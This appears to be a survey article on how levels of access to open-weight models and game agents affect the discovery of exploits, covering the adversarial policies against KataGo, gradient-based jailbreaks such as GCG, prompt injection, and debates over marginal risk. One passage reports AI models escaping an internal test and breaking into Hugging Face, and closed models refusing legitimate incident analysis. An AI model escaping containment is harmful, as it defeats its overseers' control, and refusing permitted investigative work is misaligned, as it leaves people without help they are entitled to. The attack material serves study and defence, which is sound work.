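# White-box access and the discovery of exploits in openly released agents

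## Levels of access to an AI system and what counts as an exploit

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs. Outsiders can use a closed system only through its owner's service. Both kinds of system have exploits, which are inputs or strategies that reliably make an unmodified system fail in a way its developer did not intend. People who download a model can inspect its internals and search for exploits in private. Researchers disagree about how much this speeds up the search and how often the exploits they find also work against closed systems.

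Anyone can download KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go well above the level of any human, and its latest networks from its website. Fine Art, a Go program from the Chinese company Tencent, plays on an online server called Foxweiqi. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P* reports that Fine Art won 30 of 34 games against professionals despite giving them a two-stone head start. An attacker can only play Fine Art one game at a time and sees nothing but its moves. With KataGo, the attacker can also set up any position, see how the program rates every legal move, replay a losing line repeatedly with small changes, and open the file of weights. Some of these abilities may matter a great deal for finding a winning trick, and others hardly at all. It is also unclear whether a trick found against KataGo would beat Fine Art.

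### What an attacker can see

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes KataGo's neural network as having one output that gives a probability for each possible next move and another that estimates the chance of winning. The program uses these outputs to search ahead and then plays a move. An attacker with black-box access sees only the move. Gray-box access adds these probabilities and estimates for any position the attacker enters. White-box access adds the network's weights and everything it computes along the way. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) matches very similar levels to the techniques that each allows, and the last column of the table follows its list.

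| Access | Go program | Language model | What it newly allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The move played | The text of the reply | Attempts by hand, trial-and-error search, attacks developed on another model |
| Gray-box | Also the probability of each move and the estimated chance of winning | Also the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) | Search guided by those probabilities |
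| White-box | Also weights, activations and gradients | Also weights, activations and gradients | Search guided by gradients, study of internal mechanisms, retraining |

Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next on the way from input to output. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

The gradient of a score *f* with respect to its inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is the list of partial derivatives ∂*f*/∂*x*₁ to ∂*f*/∂*x*ₙ. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that one input changes slightly. An attacker who has the weights can compute the whole gradient with one backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. An attacker who can read the score but lacks the weights can still estimate the gradient by changing the inputs slightly, one at a time, but this takes roughly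 *n* queries, and a small colour photograph has around 150,000 pixel values. The advantage of having the weights is greatest for images, because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount. Words and stones on a Go board change only in discrete steps, so for text and Go the gradient is a rougher guide to which change will help.

### The same labels for different things

Papers define levels of access differently. Wang and colleagues call their access to KataGo gray-box because they could run its network on arbitrary inputs but did not use the weights. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish white-box access, black-box access "with logits" and black-box access to generated output only. Logits are the raw scores from which a model's probabilities are computed, so the KataGo attack would count as black-box under their scheme.

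Other schemes draw the line between grey-box and white-box access differently. In Casper and colleagues' paper on audits, grey-box access can include activations as well as output probabilities, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) draws the line in the same place. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data, and one of its examples of a gray-box attacker has the model and its parameters but not the data. By that standard, an open-weight model gives only gray-box access if its developer keeps the training data secret. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the weights, training procedure and source code as white-box access, but typically not the data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which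 concerns investigations after an incident, defines grey-box access as access to logs, prompts and records of what an agent did, without any model internals.

Papers can label the same attack differently. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve prompts, keeping and recombining the ones that score best. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classes it as white-box, while *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classes it as gray-box. A claim that "black-box attacks work nearly as well" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the attacker could read scores.

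### A private copy and a view inside

Releasing the weights gives an attacker a private, frozen copy of the system and a view of its internals. Discussions of open weights often fail to distinguish the two, although an attack can rely on the copy without examining the internals.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that once a model has been downloaded, the developer has no central point from which to observe how people use it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists local use among the distinctive properties of downloadable weights, along with the developer's inability to rescind access or to monitor and moderate use. An attacker who runs the model locally pays for hardware and electricity but can otherwise query it without limit. The owner of a closed service, by contrast, usually charges by use and can cap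 the rate of queries. *Expanding External Access* warns that such caps may keep even evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. Li and colleagues add that frequent queries to a cloud service violate usage policies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that owners can also check who their customers are and watch for misuse.

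A downloaded copy of a model stays fixed, which matters for any attack that takes weeks to develop. A closed model can change during that time. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and their co-authors contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month and which the company cannot recall. An attacker can keep training against the same version of that model, and everyone else who has kept the original file has that version too.

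Wang and colleagues used a private copy of KataGo to train a second program, an adversarial policy, to beat it by legal play. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. They started the adversary from random weights because copying KataGo's would have broken their own rule against white-box access. They note that an attacker has gray-box access to a fixed opponent whenever they can run a copy of it, including a copy of commercial software. A customer could have used the same method against a Go engine they bought and ran at home, even with its weights hidden, if they could read the network's scores.

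An auditor can also study a model's internals without having a copy of it. Casper, Kolt and their co-authors describe de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can indirectly run any process on a model, including computing gradients, but cannot copy the parameters. The auditor works under the owner's supervision.

Many attacks use both the weights and unmetered queries to a local copy. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is a white-box attack on language models that uses gradients, computed from the weights, to propose changes to a short string of tokens and then tests the proposals on the model. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. That many unmetered queries are a large advantage in themselves, so an experiment that compares GCG with a handful of attempts through a paid service varies both the access to gradients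 and the number of queries. A developer that withholds the weights but sells a program that runs offline gains little protection if most of the attacker's advantage comes from having a copy to query, but a good deal if it comes from the gradients.

### Exploiting a system and changing one's own copy

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also alter them. This is a real risk of open release, but it is separate from the risk of exploits. Someone who retrains KataGo at home until it resigns on the first move changes only their own copy. An exploit against the released version works on every copy that other people run, because all the copies have the same weights.

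Casper, O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish adversarial prompts, which threaten open and closed models alike, from tampering, which is an additional threat to open models. NIST separates query access, the ability to submit inputs, from model control, the ability to change parameters. Some owners of closed models also offer a degree of model control by selling a service that retrains the model on a customer's data, as *TamperBench* (2026) observes. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared five attacks that work through the input with six that alter activations or weights, partly to see whether tampering could reveal input failures that are hard to foresee. Tampering may therefore help someone find an exploit, but there is no exploit until an input works on the unmodified model.

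Most exploits of language models are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is user input that gets the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that an outsider plants in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and that makes the agent follow the outsider's instructions. Someone who has the model's weights has little need to jailbreak a private copy, since they can remove the refusals by retraining it. Jailbreaks found on open models matter mainly because they may also work on systems that other people run, which prompt injections target by definition.

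In games, an adversary might win simply by being the better player. Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call such a win over the Go program KataGo an attack, so they looked for three results together: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a human amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. A generally strong player would not lose to the amateur, so this combination is evidence that the adversary wins through a specific weakness in KataGo.

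### How researchers measure success and cost

The commonest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack achieves its aim. The "or" hides a large difference. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the arithmetic. If each attempt at a test case succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

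1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p*), ninety attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though the attack has not improved. An attacker with a private copy can increase the number of attempts (*K*) for as long as they are willing to keep trying.

The measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested one family of attacks on three open models and found a success rate of 96.0% when they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase. The rate was 2.7% when another language model graded whether the reply contained a specific and convincing answer. On one of the three models, 31 of 50 replies were only translations of the request back into English.

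Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities it makes sense to compare and each is a valid measurement of its own quantity. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Comparisons between access levels are prone to this mistake because white-box and black-box attacks use effort in such different ways.

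Two further measures, queries and computation, describe the attacker's effort. The number of queries is how many times the attacker runs the victim, the system under attack. The amount of computation, often given in days on one graphics processor (GPU), also includes training an adversary, calculating gradients and running any helper models. An attack that makes fewer queries can still need more computation. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, GCG produced one final reply per request and a black-box method called PAIR produced up to nine, but GCG had gone through 250 optimisation steps before its reply. Some studies deliberately leave computation out. Nasr and colleagues, who fully or substantially broke all twelve defences they tried, assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence holds, not how long it takes to break. Their success rates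 are therefore weak evidence about speed.

An attack transfers if it succeeds on a system other than the one it was developed against. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, an attacker constructs the attack on a system *L*₀ and then runs it on a target *L*. The attack is direct if the two systems are the same and a transfer attack if they differ, in which case *L*₀ is called a surrogate. The transfer rate is the share of transfer attacks that succeed on *L*. The measured rate will usually be higher in a study that counts only attacks that had already succeeded on the surrogate than in one that counts every attack tried. Wang and colleagues report that people learned the KataGo exploit and then used it by hand against Fine Art, which was a transfer attack with KataGo as the surrogate.

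Game theory supplies a measure that does not depend on any particular attack. The exploitability of a fixed strategy π is

*u*(*b*, π) − *v*

where *b* is the best response, the opposing strategy that does best against π; *u* is the average payoff it earns; and *v* is the value of the game, the payoff that the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *v* is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper and has an exploitability of 1. One who chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter each loses to paper half the time and beats it a quarter of the time, for an exploitability of ¼. Choosing evenly at random brings it to 0.

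Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that nobody can compute exploitability for Go, because finding the best response would require traversing a game with about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. They instead train an opponent against the fixed strategy, and the opponent's gain is a lower bound on the true exploitability. They also note a weakness of the measure, which gives the same score to a chess program that loses to a single ingenious line of play and one that always resigns, because the best response beats both every time. The two programs differ in how much training an opponent needs to find the win, so Timbers and colleagues propose using that amount to measure a program's strength.

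## Three views of what released weights give an attacker

Researchers and companies hold three views of what an attacker gains when a developer releases a model's weights. Some think attackers can use open models to prepare attacks on closed systems. Others think the weights add little, because people already find exploits through ordinary use. Still others think access to the internals mainly helps people who look for faults in order to fix them. Much of the research behind these views had another purpose, such as testing a Go program or a defence, so the case for each view draws on several sources.

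### A practice ground for attackers

Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo must have weak spots, because no computer can work out perfect play in Go. They expected these to be hard to find because KataGo learned by playing against itself, which tends to uncover easy exploits and teach the program to avoid them. Professionals and amateurs had also played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the flaws that the adversarial policies found. If ordinary use misses such flaws, an attacker needs a program that can play a fixed opponent a huge number of times, and a private copy makes that possible.

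Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, make a similar case for text. At the time, people created most jailbreaks by inventing scenarios by hand, and automatic search had had little success. They attribute this partly to tokens being discrete. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker can change one token of a 20-token string in about 640,000 ways, far too many to try at every step. Their method, GCG, uses the gradient, and so needs the weights, to narrow these to 512 candidates.

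The danger to closed systems is that attacks may transfer to them. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn an attack on an open-source system and then use it against a closed one. The attacker would not need the closed system's weights or move probabilities, or many games against it. They also stress that their adversary found a general strategy that a person can learn, rather than one special sequence of moves. Zou and colleagues searched for strings that worked on several open models and many requests at once, to make them more likely to work on other models. They then tried the strings on commercial chatbots.

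An attacker who develops an attack on released weights avoids a closed service's query caps and monitoring during the trial and error, so the service's owner may see only the finished attack.

People who hold this view also doubt that defenders can repair models fast enough. Zou and colleagues point to computer vision, where developers almost never use the best defences against adversarial inputs. Those defences need a lot of computation, make the system worse at its normal work and usually stop only a narrowly defined kind of attack. Zou and colleagues think the "arms race" over language models may go the same way and suggest looking for alternatives to repairing models that can already produce harmful content. Wang and colleagues likewise judged the KataGo team's first repair inadequate. Even a good repair may not reach everyone who needs it, because nobody can ensure that every existing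 copy of an open model receives safety updates (*International AI Safety Report*, January 2025).

This argument extends to closed systems only if exploits found on the released model also work on them. Without such transfer, release would still endanger everyone who runs the released model.

### Little beyond what attackers already have

Nasr and colleagues give the main technical reason to doubt that weights matter much for language models. They write that in ordinary computer security, attackers use automated tools but rarely find the best attacks by purely algorithmic means. Most new attacks depend on human ingenuity, except where the search is simple, as in password cracking. With image classifiers, however, gradient-following algorithms that needed little compute broke defences far more reliably than any person could, and researchers who moved on to language models tried to repeat that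 success.

Nasr and colleagues think the approach has worked much less well for text, because the space of possible prompts is vast and a small change of wording can change the reply greatly and unpredictably. They call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, and describe existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and routinely worse than expert humans. They generally recommend methods that work directly on text. People can craft prompts by trial and error, a language model can learn to write them through reinforcement learning, or a search program can keep the most successful prompts and use a language model to vary them. None of these methods requires the target model's weights. If Nasr and colleagues are right, an attacker who can only use a closed service can't run gradient-based attacks, the least dependable method, but can still use the better ones.

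This argument is about gradients and doesn't settle how much a private copy helps an attacker. Reinforcement learning and automated search can both take many queries, and Nasr and colleagues sometimes gave their search program a detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. An attacker with a private copy has unlimited access to both queries and scores.

The second part of the case is that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues. The paper defines this as how much the models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond what closed models and existing technologies such as web search already allow. For example, an open language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but if the same information is on the internet, this does not show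 that releasing the model made anyone less safe.

Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps, based on threat modelling in computer security. The analyst first names the threat, including the attackers and their resources. In the next two steps, the analyst describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

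This framework was designed for the misuse of models in scams, disinformation and similar harms, but it also fits the search for exploits. Suppose a criminal wants to plant prompt injections in web pages that a closed agent will read. The existing risk includes every injection people can already find by paying for the service and experimenting. The existing defences include filters, query caps and account bans. The marginal risk is the additional harm the criminal can do because a similar model is available to download. Showing that someone can find an injection on the open model does not measure this marginal risk, because the criminal might have found one just as quickly on the closed agent.

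Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that closed release is safe, since the safeguards on paid services can fail too. Their framework does not always support openness. In 2024 they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven misuse studies they examined. They said these studies were insufficient on their own to show an increased risk, though not necessarily wrong. The gaps in the analysis do not show that the risk is low either.

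The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right test of openness. OpenAI used a version of this test before releasing its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how it compared gpt-oss with three open-weight Chinese models and with a "helpful-only" version of its closed model o3. The o3 version represented the most that an attacker might get out of the closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. With this kind of baseline, an open release appears to add less risk when attackers can more easily get around the safeguards on closed models.

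Good measurements remain scarce. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say it is still unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also objects that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one over time. If the baseline for each new open model is the previous one, every release may look harmless while attackers' practice models steadily improve. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers known risks and cannot account for "unknown unknowns". This limit matters for exploits because the worst ones may be of a kind nobody has thought of. An analyst who listed KataGo's known weaknesses in 2019 would have had no reason to include the ones that Wang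 and colleagues later found.

### An advantage for defenders

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) studied adversarial policies that could read a victim's internal state. They argue that white-box attacks give defenders an advantage. If seeing a system's internals makes its weaknesses easier to find, better white-box methods help whoever has that access. A developer always has full access to its own model and most attackers do not, so the developer can find and correct flaws that outsiders would struggle to find. Casper, Killian and colleagues add that outsiders may have less opportunity to practise, particularly when the developer controls access through a paid service and can limit its use.

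They recognise that open release is an exception, and give Tesla's Autopilot as an example. They say Tesla had to open-source it in 2019 because of the licences on software it had used, and that this let a lab at the Chinese company Tencent attack the system easily. Their argument is therefore a good reason for developers to study their own models from the inside, but taken alone it is also a reason to keep the weights secret, because publishing them gives attackers the access that had been the developer's advantage.

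Supporters of open release also need the premise that outsiders who want to fix faults will gain more than outsiders who want to exploit them. Kapoor and colleagues supply part of the case. Researchers, auditors and journalists can examine an open model more deeply, and in the history of digital technology wider scrutiny has revealed problems that developers missed. Several kinds of safety research need the weights. Researchers also need a model to stay available so they can repeat each other's work, and owners of closed models regularly retire old versions. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, developers of closed models also frequently adopt safety practices that others worked out on open ones.

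Companies made the same case more forcefully in July 2026. Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that OpenAI models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Many in the industry feared that the US government would respond by restricting open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Microsoft and Meta, argues that open models let many teams discover and fix vulnerabilities. It compares them with open-source software, where "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

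*AI security has to be built in the open*, from the Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance, proposes organising this work through a confidential exchange that would collect incidents and near misses, warn those affected and develop shared protections. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) says that only the developer of a closed model can examine how the model works inside.

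Supporters of openness often cite what happened at Hugging Face after the break-in. The company first tried using closed models to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like carrying one out. It then used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The episode shows an advantage of having a capable model that can be run without restrictions. But it is weak evidence that open weights help people find faults in the model itself, because Hugging Face was using the model as a tool to investigate the break-in.

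Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, agreed with much of the letter and said his company had never advocated a ban on open weights. But he disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access to AI capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where he feared an attacker could make a virus far faster than others could produce and distribute a defence. He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, and to use the results to settle such questions.

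Another argument for openness comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Security researchers now apply this idea widely, and Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they assume that an attacker knows a system's design. A defence that works only while attackers don't know about it may fail as soon as someone describes it to them.

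Kerckhoffs's principle is about how to design and test a system, so a developer can follow it without publishing anything, by testing its model against people who have full access. The comparison with ciphers is also imperfect, because a cipher has a short secret key that its users can replace if it leaks, and a neural network has no obvious equivalent. The principle requires a model to withstand attackers who have its weights if the weights count as part of the design, but keeping them secret is acceptable if they count as the key. Either way, the owner of a closed model has reason to prepare for the theft of its weights.

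### Which premises fit together

Many of these premises are compatible. People can find some exploits through ordinary use, while others remain hidden until someone runs a long automated search. Gradients can be very useful against image classifiers and much less useful against language models, as Nasr and colleagues believe.

Wang and colleagues also disagree less with Nasr and colleagues than they first appear to. The attack on KataGo did not use its gradients, so someone could accept everything Nasr and colleagues say about gradients and still think a downloadable copy helps attackers a great deal.

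Casper, Killian and colleagues' premise is that access to a model's internals speeds up the search for exploits. This helps explain both why developers should test their own models from the inside and why attackers might want the weights. It conflicts with the view that weights add little, at least for the kinds of system where the premise holds.

Marginal risk is a measure of the effects of release, so people who expect those effects to be large can accept it too. Kerckhoffs's principle also doesn't favour one side. Everyone can agree that a model should withstand an attacker who knows how it works, but they may still disagree about what to do with models that do not.

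### Speed, transfer and repair

The real disagreements are about how much faster attackers find exploits, how often those exploits transfer and whether repairs keep pace.

The disagreement about speed is over how much faster an attacker can find the same kind of exploit in the same system with the weights than without them. Those who see open models as a practice ground expect a large difference, while those who think weights add little expect skilled people and automated search to do nearly as well through a paid service. A fair test would give both attackers the same time and computing power, and would measure the effects of unlimited queries and of gradients separately. A successful attack with the weights does not settle the question, because an attack without them might also have succeeded with fewer resources.

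The practice-ground argument holds only if exploits from open models work on closed systems often enough to be worth the effort. How often is enough depends on the attacker's alternatives. If attackers can easily find exploits directly on the closed system, even those that often transfer from open models may add little. But an exploit that rarely transfers may still be valuable to an attacker who can easily try it many times, or who wants to avoid experimenting where the owner is watching. Transfer can also help defenders, because the owner of a closed model may learn of a fault from a researcher who found it in an open one. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before they published their attack.

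The dispute about repair is partly about who finds a fault first and partly about what happens afterwards. Suppose attackers find an exploit after *a* days, defenders find it after *d* days, and a repair takes another *r* days to reach users. If the attackers find it before the repair arrives, the number of days they have to use it is

*d* + *r* − *a*

If attackers would need 100 days to find an exploit without released weights, defenders would need 120, and a repair would take another 30, attackers would have 50 days to use the exploit before it was fixed. If release cuts the attackers' search to 40 days and the defenders' to 60, attackers still have 50 days. If it cuts the defenders' search only to 90 days, attackers have 80. Supporters of openness expect many outside teams to shorten the defenders' search by at least as many days as the attackers'. Opponents doubt this, and also doubt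 that repairs are quick, since a repair may fail against the next version of the attack. People who keep running an old copy of an open model never get the repair.

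## How fast exploits are found in game agents

Games are useful for studying how fast exploits are found because researchers can count the attacker's effort. They freeze a trained agent, the victim, have a second agent play against it, and record how many games or time steps the second agent needs before it wins reliably. Freezing the victim also makes the problem easier, because the victim becomes part of the environment and the attacker is in effect playing a single-player game. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, can then find a way to win.

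### Attacks that see only the victim's moves

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained to play simple sports. In "Kick and Defend", one humanoid takes a penalty kick against another. In "You Shall Not Pass", a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The other two games are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". The victims had trained against older versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The attacking agents trained for 20 million, 1.5% to 2.9% as many.

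Each adversary got a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Gleave and colleagues downloaded the victims' public weights but used them only to run the victims. The adversaries learned without access to the victims' weights, activations or probabilities. The attack was therefore black-box, but the attackers had private copies of the victims and could play as many games as they liked.

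The adversary in You Shall Not Pass lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched. This adversary won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse than before against a normal blocker but beat the adversary 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw rather than by blocking it.

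The attack's success varied by game and by victim. In humanoid sumo an adversary loses at once if it falls, so the adversaries learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the kneeling opponent, but the adversaries' win rates against two other victims were 62% and 45%, lower than those of normal opponents. The ant adversaries did poorly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because an ant's joints take up only 15 numbers in its opponent's observations, compared with 24 for a humanoid, so the adversary has fewer ways to confuse its opponent.

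Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. The full effort was larger because the researchers first tried 100 random combinations of training settings, then reported the best of five runs against each victim. The attack still took little compute, and it didn't require access to the victim's internals.

These victims were much easier targets than a superhuman Go program. Wang and colleagues point out that the victims played below human level, and that an adversary in a robot game can often win by causing small changes in the victim's movements. A Go program chooses among discrete moves, so a slight change in its probabilities usually doesn't change its choice.

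An attacker with black-box access also needs a way to act in the game. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an earlier attack on teams of cooperating agents required control of at least one team member, which attackers usually cannot count on having.

### How the KataGo attack works

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo trained by playing itself, but Wang and colleagues trained their adversary through "victim-play", in which it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learns only from positions where it is its turn to move, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

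Before each move, the adversary looks ahead using Monte-Carlo tree search, the method that KataGo itself uses. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. It starts from the current board, follows a series of moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, evaluates that position with a neural network, and adds it. Suppose the search has reached position *x* and it is the adversary's turn. It goes next to whichever position *c*, one legal move away, has the highest value of

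*V*(*c*) + *α* · *p*(*c*) · √(*S*(*x*) − 1) / (1 + *S*(*c*))

*V*(*c*) is the average estimated value, for the adversary, of the positions explored so far from *c* onwards. *p*(*c*) is the probability that the adversary's own network gives the move to *c*. *S*(*x*) and *S*(*c*) count the positions explored from *x* and *c*, and the constant *α* sets how strongly the search favours moves it has examined little. The counts and averages leave out positions where it is KataGo's turn, unless the game has ended there.

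For example, if *α* is 1 and *S*(*x*) is 101, the square root is 10. A move with a value of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 59 explored positions beyond it scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/60 = 0.60. Another move with a value of 0.45, a probability of 0.2 and 9 explored positions beyond it scores 0.45 + 0.2 × 10/10 = 0.65. The second move scores higher because it has been explored less, so the search looks at it next.

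The adversary's search differs from ordinary tree search mainly in how it handles KataGo's turns. Ordinary tree search uses the same kind of formula for both players, with the signs reversed for the opponent, so it models the opponent as choosing whatever is worst for the searcher. This makes a trap look worthless, because a good opponent would avoid it. The adversary's search instead runs KataGo's network on the position and picks a reply at random according to the network's move probabilities. If the network gives a blunder a probability of 70%, about 70% of the search's visits to that position continue with the blunder. After the search, the adversary picks its own move at random, favouring the moves it explored most.

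Modelling KataGo by its network's move probabilities is exact when KataGo plays without search, because it then draws its moves from those probabilities. When KataGo searches, this model underestimates KataGo's strength. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried running KataGo's full search inside the adversary's at each of KataGo's turns. This is more accurate, but multiplies the computation by the number of positions KataGo examines per move. One adversary, trained only against KataGo without search, played against KataGo examining eight positions per move. It won 15% of its games with the simpler model and 88% when it simulated KataGo's full search.

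The adversary's network started with random weights, and a random player loses almost every game against a strong one, so Wang and colleagues trained it on a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weak version and move to the next when it won more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest network, the researchers gave that network more and more search, up to 131,072 positions per move. For most of this last stage, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on. KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, so the adversary could learn something even from games it lost.

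### Two ways to beat KataGo

The first adversary beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass consecutively. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones around the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules in these games, KataGo had to capture them first, and territory that still contained them did not count. KataGo passed before capturing them, and the adversary then passed too and won on points.

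This exploit worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only three. Wang and colleagues dispute the suggestion that KataGo was merely following human custom by passing when the game seemed to be over. They say that they had switched off the optional features that make it play this way, and that it lost under the rules it had trained on. The adversary could not beat KataGo when KataGo examined 32 or more positions per move.

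Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early and trained another adversary from scratch. It found a different exploit, which also worked on the version without the rule. The adversary first makes a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that forms a closed loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures it, usually winning the game. In one game that an expert analysed, the adversary began its encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move until move 189. The expert thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found that move.

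David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging these circular groups, which are rare in normal games. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of a losing game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. At ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72%, but this figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to a little over 80%. At that setting, KataGo can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing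 move in all five even after examining a billion continuations of each.

The adversary itself remained a poor player. It played over 2,300 public games on an online server and ended up with a novice's rank.

### What the attack cost

The table compares the two successful training runs with KataGo's. Wang and colleagues measure computation in days on one Nvidia V100, a data-centre processor.

| | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's GPU-days | Games | Share of KataGo's games |
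|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing adversary | 20.4 | 0.13% | 91,800 | 0.16% |
| Cyclic adversary | 2,223 | 14% | 1.01 million | 1.8% |
| KataGo | 15,881 or more | | 56.6 million | |

Training the cyclic adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo but only 1.8% as many games, because each game took almost eight times as much computation on average. The adversary's network was small and needed about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. Most of the computation went to KataGo's search late in the curriculum. An attacker who wants to beat a program that searches for a long time on each move must run that search throughout training.

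The cyclic adversary was winning most of its games well before its training ended. After 750 GPU-days, it won 65% of games against KataGo with the passing rule and a search of 4,096 positions per move. It won 94% after 1,206 GPU-days, and roughly a thousand more GPU-days raised this to only 95.7%. The additional training helped more against KataGo with deeper search. There, the adversary had to learn slower traps, in which KataGo's decisive mistake came more moves before the capture and was harder for its search to detect in advance.

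These figures cover only the training of the two final adversaries, not earlier experiments. But 15,881 GPU-days is a lower bound for KataGo, so the adversaries' shares of KataGo's computation may be too high. The cyclic attack would take about three weeks to train on a hundred V100s, which a company or a well-funded laboratory could afford but most individuals could not.

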